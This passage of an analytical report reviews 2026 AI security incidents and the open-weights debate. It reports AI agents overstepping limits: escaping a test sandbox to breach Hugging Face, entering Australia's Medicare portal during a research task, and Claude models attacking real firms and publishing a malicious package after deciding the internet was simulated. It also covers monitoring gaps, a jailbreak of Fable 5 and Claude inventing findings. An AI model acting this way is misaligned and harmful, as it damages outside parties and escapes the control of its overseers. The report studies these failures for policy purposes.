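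OpenAI blocked ExploitGym that day and by 25 July had stopped all use of the experimental model. It has since tightened the isolation of its research systems and expanded automated monitoring of what agents write as they reason. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate does not cover whether the team would have acted, and in June staff saw an alert and let the test continue.

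Hugging Face described the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible, and its description supports the main facts of OpenAI's account. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike check key findings, and it worked with two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, on an assessment of the models' behaviour. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written soon after the disclosure by the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats, advised reading OpenAI's account sceptically. This was sensible at the time, since a story about a model that escapes and hacks a partner also advertises the model.

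SANS Internet Storm Center also stressed that OpenAI had removed protections on purpose, so the incident did not reflect normal use of a public product. In OpenAI's follow-up tests, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions of its public products. The tests were preliminary and run by the company responsible for the incident, but a large difference is plausible. The breach is better evidence about how developers handle models internally than about what ordinary customers can expect.

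### An agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into a government system in June, and nobody had noticed. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had asked this agent to look up public spending on medicine, not to take a hacking test.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents the government released to parliament, describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of program files and settings and had written a small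 test file to the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. The portal holds statistics, which probably limited the damage more than anything the agent or its developer did.

The delay in reporting was worse than the known damage:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
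| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after searching old agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Government security staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

The government added to the delay. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. But OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days, including four weeks when it knew about the breach but had not told the victim. Albanese called the situation unacceptable, ordered an urgent review and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. The government also plans to use what it learned when it writes a law on AI standards.

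This case weakens one excuse for the Hugging Face breach, which is that OpenAI had told its models to attack something in ExploitGym and they attacked the wrong thing. The Medicare agent had an ordinary research task, of a kind many companies now give agents, and broke into a computer because the information it was looking for was hard to get. Ax Sharma, a researcher at the security company Manifold Security, told Coker that if a laboratory with OpenAI's resources could not see this happening in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

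### Four break-ins by Claude

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth incident, which the first search had missed, became public on 9 September, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

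All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, the security company that also tested GLM-5.3, had built the exercises. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed left the connection open. Claude still had its safety training, but the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public service were off.

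| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic found out in August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the main public library of Python software | PyPI removed the package after about an hour |
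| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The Mythos 5 case worried Anthropic most. Fifteen real systems installed the package during the hour it was online. One belonged to a security company that scans new software for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Early in the run, Claude had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, but it then decided that everything it saw was part of the simulation.

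#### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic at first blamed mainly the set-up, writing in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It contrasted them with OpenAI's incidents, in which models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped by itself.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It had rerun the models from various points in the original transcripts, changing what they saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. The research model's decision to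 stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of its reruns. Opus 4.7 looked somewhat better, because it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic deserves credit for revising its account, but the revision also shows how little anyone should rely on a developer's first version. Anthropic admits that it made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. METR is now investigating and has wide access to transcripts and staff.

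A separate incident makes the misconfiguration look less important. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, again without its cyber safeguards. Closing the accidental connection would have prevented the four earlier cases without improving how the model behaved when it had internet access.

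#### What monitoring would have caught

Two of the three organisations in the July disclosure had not noticed the attacks when Anthropic reached them, and without the review they might never have found out. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third. It later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It was thorough but not independent, because Anthropic used its own model to look for that model's misbehaviour.

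Anthropic also tested its current protections on the transcripts of the first three incidents. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have blocked two. Newer monitors that can interrupt a model as it works caught the behaviour reliably, but a new monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. These results suggest that Anthropic protected its public customers better than it protected outsiders from its own tests.

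Newer models also behaved better in a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how far the 30% figure applies to real systems. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed any of this. The company has since added tests for these behaviours, tightened the isolation of its test environments and set requirements for outside partners.

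Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. In August, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported that a Meta model had entered a real company's systems. In September, The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* reported that Google's model had done the same to three companies. Including OpenAI and Anthropic, this has happened at four large developers, so carelessness at a single company cannot explain it. All four were testing models that could break into real systems, and their precautions had not kept up with the models' abilities.

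### Customers who misused Claude

In the cases described so far, nobody intended the agents to attack outsiders. Anthropic has also documented people who deliberately used its public service for such attacks. A host's safeguards are meant to prevent deliberate misuse, so these cases are a better test of what hosting a model can achieve.

#### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

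People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, from finding flaws to sorting stolen data by intelligence value. In one break-in described in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. For example, it reported credentials that did not work.

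Claude's refusal training failed because the operators lied about who they were and what the work was for. Monitoring eventually detected the attack from its length and intensity, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets. Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and warned victims and authorities. The bans ended the group's access through those accounts but could not retrieve the stolen data.

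Outsiders have to take much of Anthropic's account on trust, because only the company has the logs. The day after publication, it corrected the report to say that Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second, rather than thousands per second. It also used the report to argue that defenders need Claude, which it sells. None of this gives much reason to doubt that the campaign took place, since a company gains little by falsely reporting that spies misused its product.

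#### The threat report of September 2026

A year later, the same way of working had spread to criminals and individuals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns.

One hacking operation was consistent with the work of Midnight Blizzard, a group that public reporting links to Russian espionage. It targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. They used AI at every stage, including to organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

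Other users were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. They broke into another software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work in that operation.

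Anthropic disrupted every operation it describes, but in several the attackers had already stolen large amounts of data. The ShinyHunters affiliates also stole their victims' API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer to an AI service, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Account bans are less useful against stolen keys, because the traffic appears to come from a legitimate customer and the thief may have other keys.

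Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and attributes this to their stronger safeguards. That may be right, but customers had Fable 5 for little more than two of the months the report covers, because it came out on 9 June and was unavailable for most of that month. Mythos models went only to selected users. The report also cannot show how much misuse Anthropic missed. It describes the most notable cases the company found, not a representative sample, and a criminal who kept an operation small might have gone unnoticed.

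By monitoring a public AI service, a developer can end an operation, identify victims and learn what to look for next. But in the cases Anthropic describes in detail, monitoring did not stop attackers before they had done considerable harm.

### The order that took two models offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received the Commerce Department's order, which covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

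Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. American customers lost access too, although the order did not cover them. So did the security teams using Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's trusted access programme for defenders. Older Claude models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the order as the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

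#### The stated reason

The order cited national security. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get past their safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern.

The company later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to make it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, and the order fails the marginal-risk test that NTIA recommended in 2024.

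This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its products back on sale and acknowledges that no safeguards are perfect. Officials who had just learned of a bypass in a powerful new model had some reason to act before they knew how serious it was. But the order was a poor fit for that concern, because it covered only foreigners and a bypass works just as well for an American criminal.

#### How access came back

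On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group, which Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days in force, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to resolve the dispute, and it says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Such a scale might have helped in June, when there was no agreed way to decide whether this bypass was serious enough to justify a recall.

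DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. But Anthropic's customers had already been using Fable 5 for three days when it disappeared without warning.

### The incidents compared

| Incident | Cause | Model status | Who noticed | Could the developer stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Agents cheated on a hacking test | Internal test | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes, but it recognised the breach only after it had ended |
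| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Agent went beyond a research task | Internal use | OpenAI, almost two months later | Yes in principle, but it was not watching |
| Four Claude incidents, from January 2026 | Open internet connection and reckless models | Internal tests built by a partner | Anthropic, in later reviews | Yes in principle, but it was not watching; one model stopped itself |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Customers lied to the model | Public service | Anthropic | Yes, by banning accounts, after some break-ins had succeeded |
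| Hacking with Claude, December 2025 to August 2026 | Criminals and spies misused accounts and stolen keys | Public service | Anthropic | Yes, often after large thefts |
| Loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Government order | Public service and trusted access | Customers, at once | No, the government had to lift the order |

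## Do open weights help defenders more than attackers?

The advocates' best example is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. The agents had left too many recorded actions to reconstruct by hand, so Hugging Face's staff gave the records to AI models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the staff started with Claude Opus and Claude Fable, which refused a large part of the work. An investigator has to show the model the attacker's commands and malicious code, and the safeguards on the hosted models treated this like a request to launch an attack.

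Hugging Face then ran Nvidia's 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. With the model's help, staff worked out what the agents had done, which credentials they had touched and which of their actions were decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the records left the company.

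Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves, before they need it.

Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models, so it benefits if people accept the lesson. It also distributes models that could help attackers. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) cites a count by ThreatDown, which sells security software, of more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers advertise them as free of guardrails. These were downloaded 22 million times in 30 days. Still, the account of the refusals is believable, because Anthropic had itself said that building safeguards both strong and precise enough was a major challenge, since cybersecurity has helpful and destructive uses.

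GLM-5.2 helped to explain the attack afterwards but did not stop it. It was much worse than the best closed models at building exploits, but investigating an attack doesn't require that skill. The case is therefore a better argument for keeping models like GLM-5.2 available than for publishing every stronger model that follows.

### Equal tools and many eyes

Advocates argue that attackers ignore usage policies, so defenders need tools that are just as good. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in OpenAI's statement about the breach (OpenAI, 2026). Willison (2026) complains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Claude Fable 5 would not proofread that article. Willison sees a risk that restrictions meant to make people safer will make them less safe, because Chinese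 open-weight models appear to have no such restrictions.

Advocates also borrow from open-source software the idea that flaws are easier to find when many people look for them. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, written for the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, Frank expects an open ecosystem to find and repair flaws faster than one that treats open models as threats.

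Some test results support the claim about equal tools. Axios reported in June that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. GLM-5.3 later matched the best closed models at finding known flaws but trailed them at exploiting flaws. That difference slightly favours defenders, because they mostly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them. The advantage may not have lasted, since in November AISI rated Kimi K3.1 Pro about level with Claude Mythos 5.

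In the reply Anthropic published to the July letter, Dario Amodei disputes that broad access necessarily favors defenders and thinks it is at least as likely to favor attackers.

A weakness of the many-eyes argument, which also troubles the maintainers of open-source programs, is that attackers can look for flaws too. On a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026), Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, admitted to being tempted to assume that any flaw found with a language model is "trivially discoverable by others". If so, keeping such a flaw secret while someone writes a fix achieves little. Wider access would help defenders only if they could fix the flaws they found before attackers exploited them.

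### Biology

Amodei expects defenders to be at the greatest disadvantage in biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of the work involved. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine maker has to design, test and manufacture its product, and health workers then have to give it to people one at a time. The same AI model might speed up the design but would help much less with the other steps.

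Frank replies that biological attackers are held back by the need for skill and equipment, by controls on purchases, and by the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, rather than by a lack of written information. Frank wants Congress to strengthen these controls directly, because foreign open models will remain available whatever American developers do.

Frank's points are about how likely an attack is, and stronger screening would help whichever model an attacker used. These points don't address Amodei's concern about how slow the defence would be if an attack succeeded. Frank also says that closed models can provide much of the same text, but this overlooks the classifiers that providers run alongside those models.

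Neither offers a measurement, but the case that open weights favour defenders is much weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. Many researchers studying a virus may find a dangerous property, but that does not bring a vaccine much closer. The evidence from cybersecurity shows that defence can be hard even when a fix takes a few lines of code.

### One flaw, from discovery to attack

Anthropic used Claude to find a critical flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing blogs and newsletters. The flaw let anyone read a site's database without logging in. Ghost's developers, who say the program runs more than 100,000 websites, released a fixed version in February 2026. SecurityWeek reported that the flaw became public at the same time.

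Defenders had found the flaw first, and anyone who installed the new version was safe, but some site owners did not install it. Intertec Systems' *CVE-2026-26980 Ghost Exploited to Hijack 700+ Sites for ClickFix Attacks* dates the first observed attacks to 7 May, at least nine weeks after the repair. The attackers took over sites and added code meant to trick visitors into infecting their own computers. ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026) reports that by late May, researchers at the Chinese security company QiAnXin had identified more than 700 affected domains, including those of universities and cybersecurity firms.

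That is under 1% of the sites that use Ghost, so the repair may have protected many of the others. It may also have helped the attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Nobody has reported that the attackers used AI for this, but Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 can cheaply turn published Firefox repairs into working exploits. A model like that shortens the time an attacker needs after a repair comes out, but doesn't make busy site owners install the repair sooner.

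The outcome can be much worse when the attacker finds the flaw first. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test by exploiting an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and its maker, JFrog, could repair it only afterwards. In the release notes for the repaired version, JFrog credited OpenAI with reporting eight flaws (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). Advocates of open weights argue that a defender with an equally good model might have found the flaw earlier. But that defender would have had to think of checking Artifactory, and JFrog would have had to repair the flaw in time.

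### More discoveries than repairs

The largest public record of what happens to flaws found by AI comes from a closed model. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations search important software with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2025 to 2 November 2026:

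| Stage | Number of flaws | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Repaired in a released version | 629 | 1.7% |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts fewer repairs than Anthropic does, including only the 217 flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without being marked fixed. By VulnCheck's count, maintainers had repaired 4.3% of the flaws reported to them (217 ÷ 5,083), compared with 12.4% by Anthropic's count (629 ÷ 5,087).

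Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's higher figure includes every repair maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and ends its post with an advertisement, which may partly explain the post's harsh tone. Anthropic has the opposite incentive. By either count, more than 85% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers were still unrepaired.

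The dashboard leaves out repairs that Glasswing's partners make to their own products. Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many repairs as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Large companies with paid security staff may therefore be benefiting much more from these models than volunteer projects are.

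People are the main bottleneck, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company finds flaws faster than they can check them. Anthropic now offers projects free scans and lets maintainers check the results themselves, which moves some of the work onto them. By early November, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of the 45 reports received from Anthropic. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and six were minor ones.

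Claude also tends to exaggerate how serious a flaw is. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity) compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer with hundreds of reports cannot rely on Claude's rating to decide which to read first. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) described the procedures for handling such reports as "bursting at the seams".

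AI could in principle write the repairs too. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this at the software company 1Password by having ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious flaws (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and broke nothing else. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes or changed how the program worked. Mierczuk and colleagues still think models can help when skilled engineers supervise them closely, but such engineers are in short supply.

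#### Zhipu's open shield

When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August, it argued that open weights help defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote, according to Axios. "It must also have an open shield." Baptista and Chen reported that the company's Open Source Shield programme offers audits of selected projects and access to models for defensive work.

Zhipu also opened a public ledger of flaws found with its models. On 18 August it listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 of critical or high severity, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Zhipu had published the details of only 53 and was withholding the rest to give maintainers time to fix them. These figures show that GLM models can find many flaws, but not how many have been fixed.

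These findings are weak evidence that open weights help defenders by letting many people look for flaws. One security firm, Clouditera, submitted 56% of them, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University submitted another 325, bringing their combined share to 69%. Most of the work therefore came from two organised teams, as it might have under a trusted access programme. Zhipu also held back GLM-5.3's weights for just two weeks, while the projects Stanley works with allow up to 90 days for a repair. Some of the flaws were probably still unrepaired when the weights came out, and an attacker with the same model could have looked for them.

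#### The share that attackers exploit

So far, attackers are not exploiting a growing share of known security flaws, as they might be if AI were helping them much more than defenders. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that public records worldwide gained more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

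Attackers exploit more flaws when the total grows, even if the share they exploit stays steady. At 1.4%, they would have exploited about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. Some of the 2026 flaws are so new that attackers may not have used them yet. However, many of the extra flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and recording a flaw is usually the first step towards repairing it. The steady share is evidence against a sudden advantage for attackers, but it does not separate the effect of open-weight models from that of closed ones.

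VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited an even lower share of the flaws credited to Anthropic, two of 442 (0.45%), including the Ghost flaw. At the usual rate of 1.4%, the total would be about six. VulnCheck interprets the low share as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that Anthropic reported the flaws early enough for people to fix them. With numbers this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

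VulnCheck also draws too much from the ledger's duplicates, which rose from two to 1,670 between September and November. It sees them as proof that other people find and repair flaws while Anthropic delays, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings. The 18 flaws that maintainers had already repaired when Anthropic reported them are better evidence for VulnCheck's argument. That number is small, but it shows that several people can find the same flaw independently, as Stanley suspected.

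### The time defenders have to prepare

AISI describes the capability gap as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model of similar ability without its safeguards. Whether the four to seven months that AISI measured in July are enough depends on how long each step takes:

*time to spare = capability gap − (time to find + time to repair + time to install)*

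Suppose the gap is 150 days. The maker of a browser that updates itself might take 30 days to find and check a flaw, 14 to repair it and 14 to get the repair onto most computers, which leaves 92 days to spare. For a hospital that depends on a small open-source project, the total could be 210 days: 30 to find and check the flaw, 90 if the project uses a full embargo, and another 90 for the hospital to install the repair. The hospital would then be exposed for 60 days after attackers get the model. The 90 days for installation are in line with a figure from Moody's, reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October, that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

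The summer of 2026 was a rough test of whether defenders get enough time to prepare. Glasswing's first partners got Mythos Preview in April, and in August Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched it at building exploits. In early September, Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 26,153 candidate flaws in open-source software and 421 repairs. Only about a tenth of the candidates had reached the public ledger. Many of the rest may have been harmless or mistaken, and GLM-5.3 would not find all of them. Still, its weights were public before maintainers had heard about most of the candidates.

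A longer gap would help only if defenders used the time better. Money for repairs might help as much as another month of delay. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help open-source projects secure their software, including by fixing known flaws. However, the credits don't pay for the engineers who have to check the AI's work.

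### Trusted access or open release

Preparation time helps only the defenders who get a strong model early, and who gets one depends on trusted access programmes. Glasswing began with about 50 participants. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the June expansion added companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. Most organisations were still outside the programme. In May, Anthropic changed the rules on sharing participants' findings after lawmakers and others argued that the restrictions could disadvantage smaller organisations (Quartz, 2026).

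Open release avoids this selection but still excludes defenders who can't run the model themselves. Hugging Face had servers that could run GLM-5.2 and staff who knew how to use it. A small charity without these could rent the model from a host, but it would then be sending its credentials to someone else's machines.

| | Trusted access to a closed model | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders who miss out | Small organisations, late applicants, and foreign users during the US order of June | Those without the hardware or the skill |
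| What an attacker needs | A false identity, a stolen account or a way past the safeguards | The same hardware and skill as a defender |
| Where sensitive records go | To the provider | They can stay in-house |
| Who can end access | The provider or a government | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |

Better vetting would probably have solved part of Hugging Face's problem. Techzine had reported in May that Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let vetted professionals use models without some of the safeguards. The programme covered Opus, one of the models that refused Hugging Face's requests, but not yet Fable. OpenAI had a similar programme, and Mierczuk and colleagues used both in their tests. Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, therefore overstated the problem when she told SecureWorld that no leading provider offered legitimate investigators a verified way around the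 safeguards.

But an organisation has to join before an attack, because it cannot wait for approval during one. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the breach. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic has since October offered three levels of vetted access that include its most capable models. A company that applies in advance therefore now has a better chance of avoiding refusals. An emergency route that providers could open within hours would help companies that had not applied.

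Even with vetted access to a hosted model, Hugging Face would have had to send the credentials outside the company. When it began its investigation, it did not know whose model had attacked it. If it had sent its records to OpenAI, it would have given a list of stolen credentials to the company whose agents had stolen them. OpenAI would probably have handled the list properly, but a victim cannot count on that while the attacker is still unknown. Defenders therefore have good reason to want a model on their own machines for this kind of work, and GLM-5.2 was already capable enough to do it.

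## Do closed-model failures weaken the case for restricting open weights?

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Microsoft published the industry letter on open weights three days later. The signatories did not mention the break-in, but one of their arguments fits it closely. Closed models, they wrote, "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", so relying on them alone is not inherently safe. Spelled out and applied to the year's incidents, the reasoning runs as follows:

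1. Closed models have broken into other people's systems, criminals and spies have misused them, and a government order has taken two of them away from their users.
2. Keeping a model's weights private therefore does not make it safe.
3. A government that restricts open weights assumes that closed models are safe.
4. Governments should therefore not single out open release.

The incidents establish the first step, although none involved the theft of a closed model's weights, which "breached" could also mean. The second step follows from the first.

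The third step fails because a government can accept that closed models are dangerous and still restrict the publication of weights, as long as publication adds to the danger. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, compares open weights to a pistol left on a table and closed models to a pistol locked in a cabinet. Thieves sometimes break into cabinets, but that doesn't justify leaving the pistol on the table.

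Whether the conclusion holds depends on what "single out" means. If it means strict rules for open release and none for closed models, the incidents are a good reason to object, because closed models from four large developers entered real systems without permission. If it means any rule that applies only to open weights, the incidents don't settle the matter, because publishing a model's weights has consequences that hosting the model does not. Casper and colleagues start from the view that open-weight models pose different challenges for managing risk.

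The signatories were also objecting to restrictions that officials had discussed but not imposed. In 2026 the US government was stricter with closed models than with open ones. It ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models, and its voluntary review reportedly exempts American open-weight models.

### One test for every incident

A fairer way to use the incidents is to ask whether each would have been more likely, easier to notice or easier to stop if the developer had already published the weights of the model involved.

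| Kind of incident | Likelier? | Easier to notice? | Easier to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during a developer's own tests and research | No, the cause was how the developer ran the model | No, but outsiders might have found the model's bad tendencies earlier | No |
| Misuse by customers | Probably, because classifiers and bans would no longer deter anyone | No, a private operator's logs are out of reach | No, there would be no account to close |
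| Loss of access through a government order | No, downloaded copies would have kept working | No difference, customers noticed at once | Yes, users could have carried on with their own copies |

The answers differ so much between the rows that "closed models failed too" is not a useful summary of the year.

### Break-ins during tests

The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped because OpenAI had weakened their safeguards and put them in a flawed sandbox, not because their weights were private.

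A developer that plans to publish its weights also risks agents escaping during testing. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, and Moonshot tested whether Kimi K3.1 Pro could attack recent software. If agents had escaped from either company's tests, the damage would have come before anyone downloaded the weights. These incidents are therefore a reason to regulate how developers contain and monitor powerful models, whether or not they plan to release the weights.

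Chinese laboratories have drawn a different lesson. EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026), a post on a small blog, responds to criticism from Zhipu and others that closed weights are "dangerous", and calls it disingenuous to suggest that the danger lies in some property of the model. The post offers this relation, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

*operational risk ∝ (reasoning × tools × authority × connectivity × persistence × scale) ÷ (containment × monitoring × policy enforcement)*

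The blogger worked out this formula in a chat with GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has measured most of its terms or shown that they multiply, so it is more a checklist than a formula. It still describes the Hugging Face break-in well. OpenAI had trained the experimental model to be persistent, many agents were working at once, and both containment and monitoring were weak.

The relation has no term for whether a model is open or closed, but publishing the weights still matters because it determines who controls the three terms at the bottom. The developer sets those terms for a hosted model, while each operator sets them for a downloaded one, and some operators will set them close to zero.

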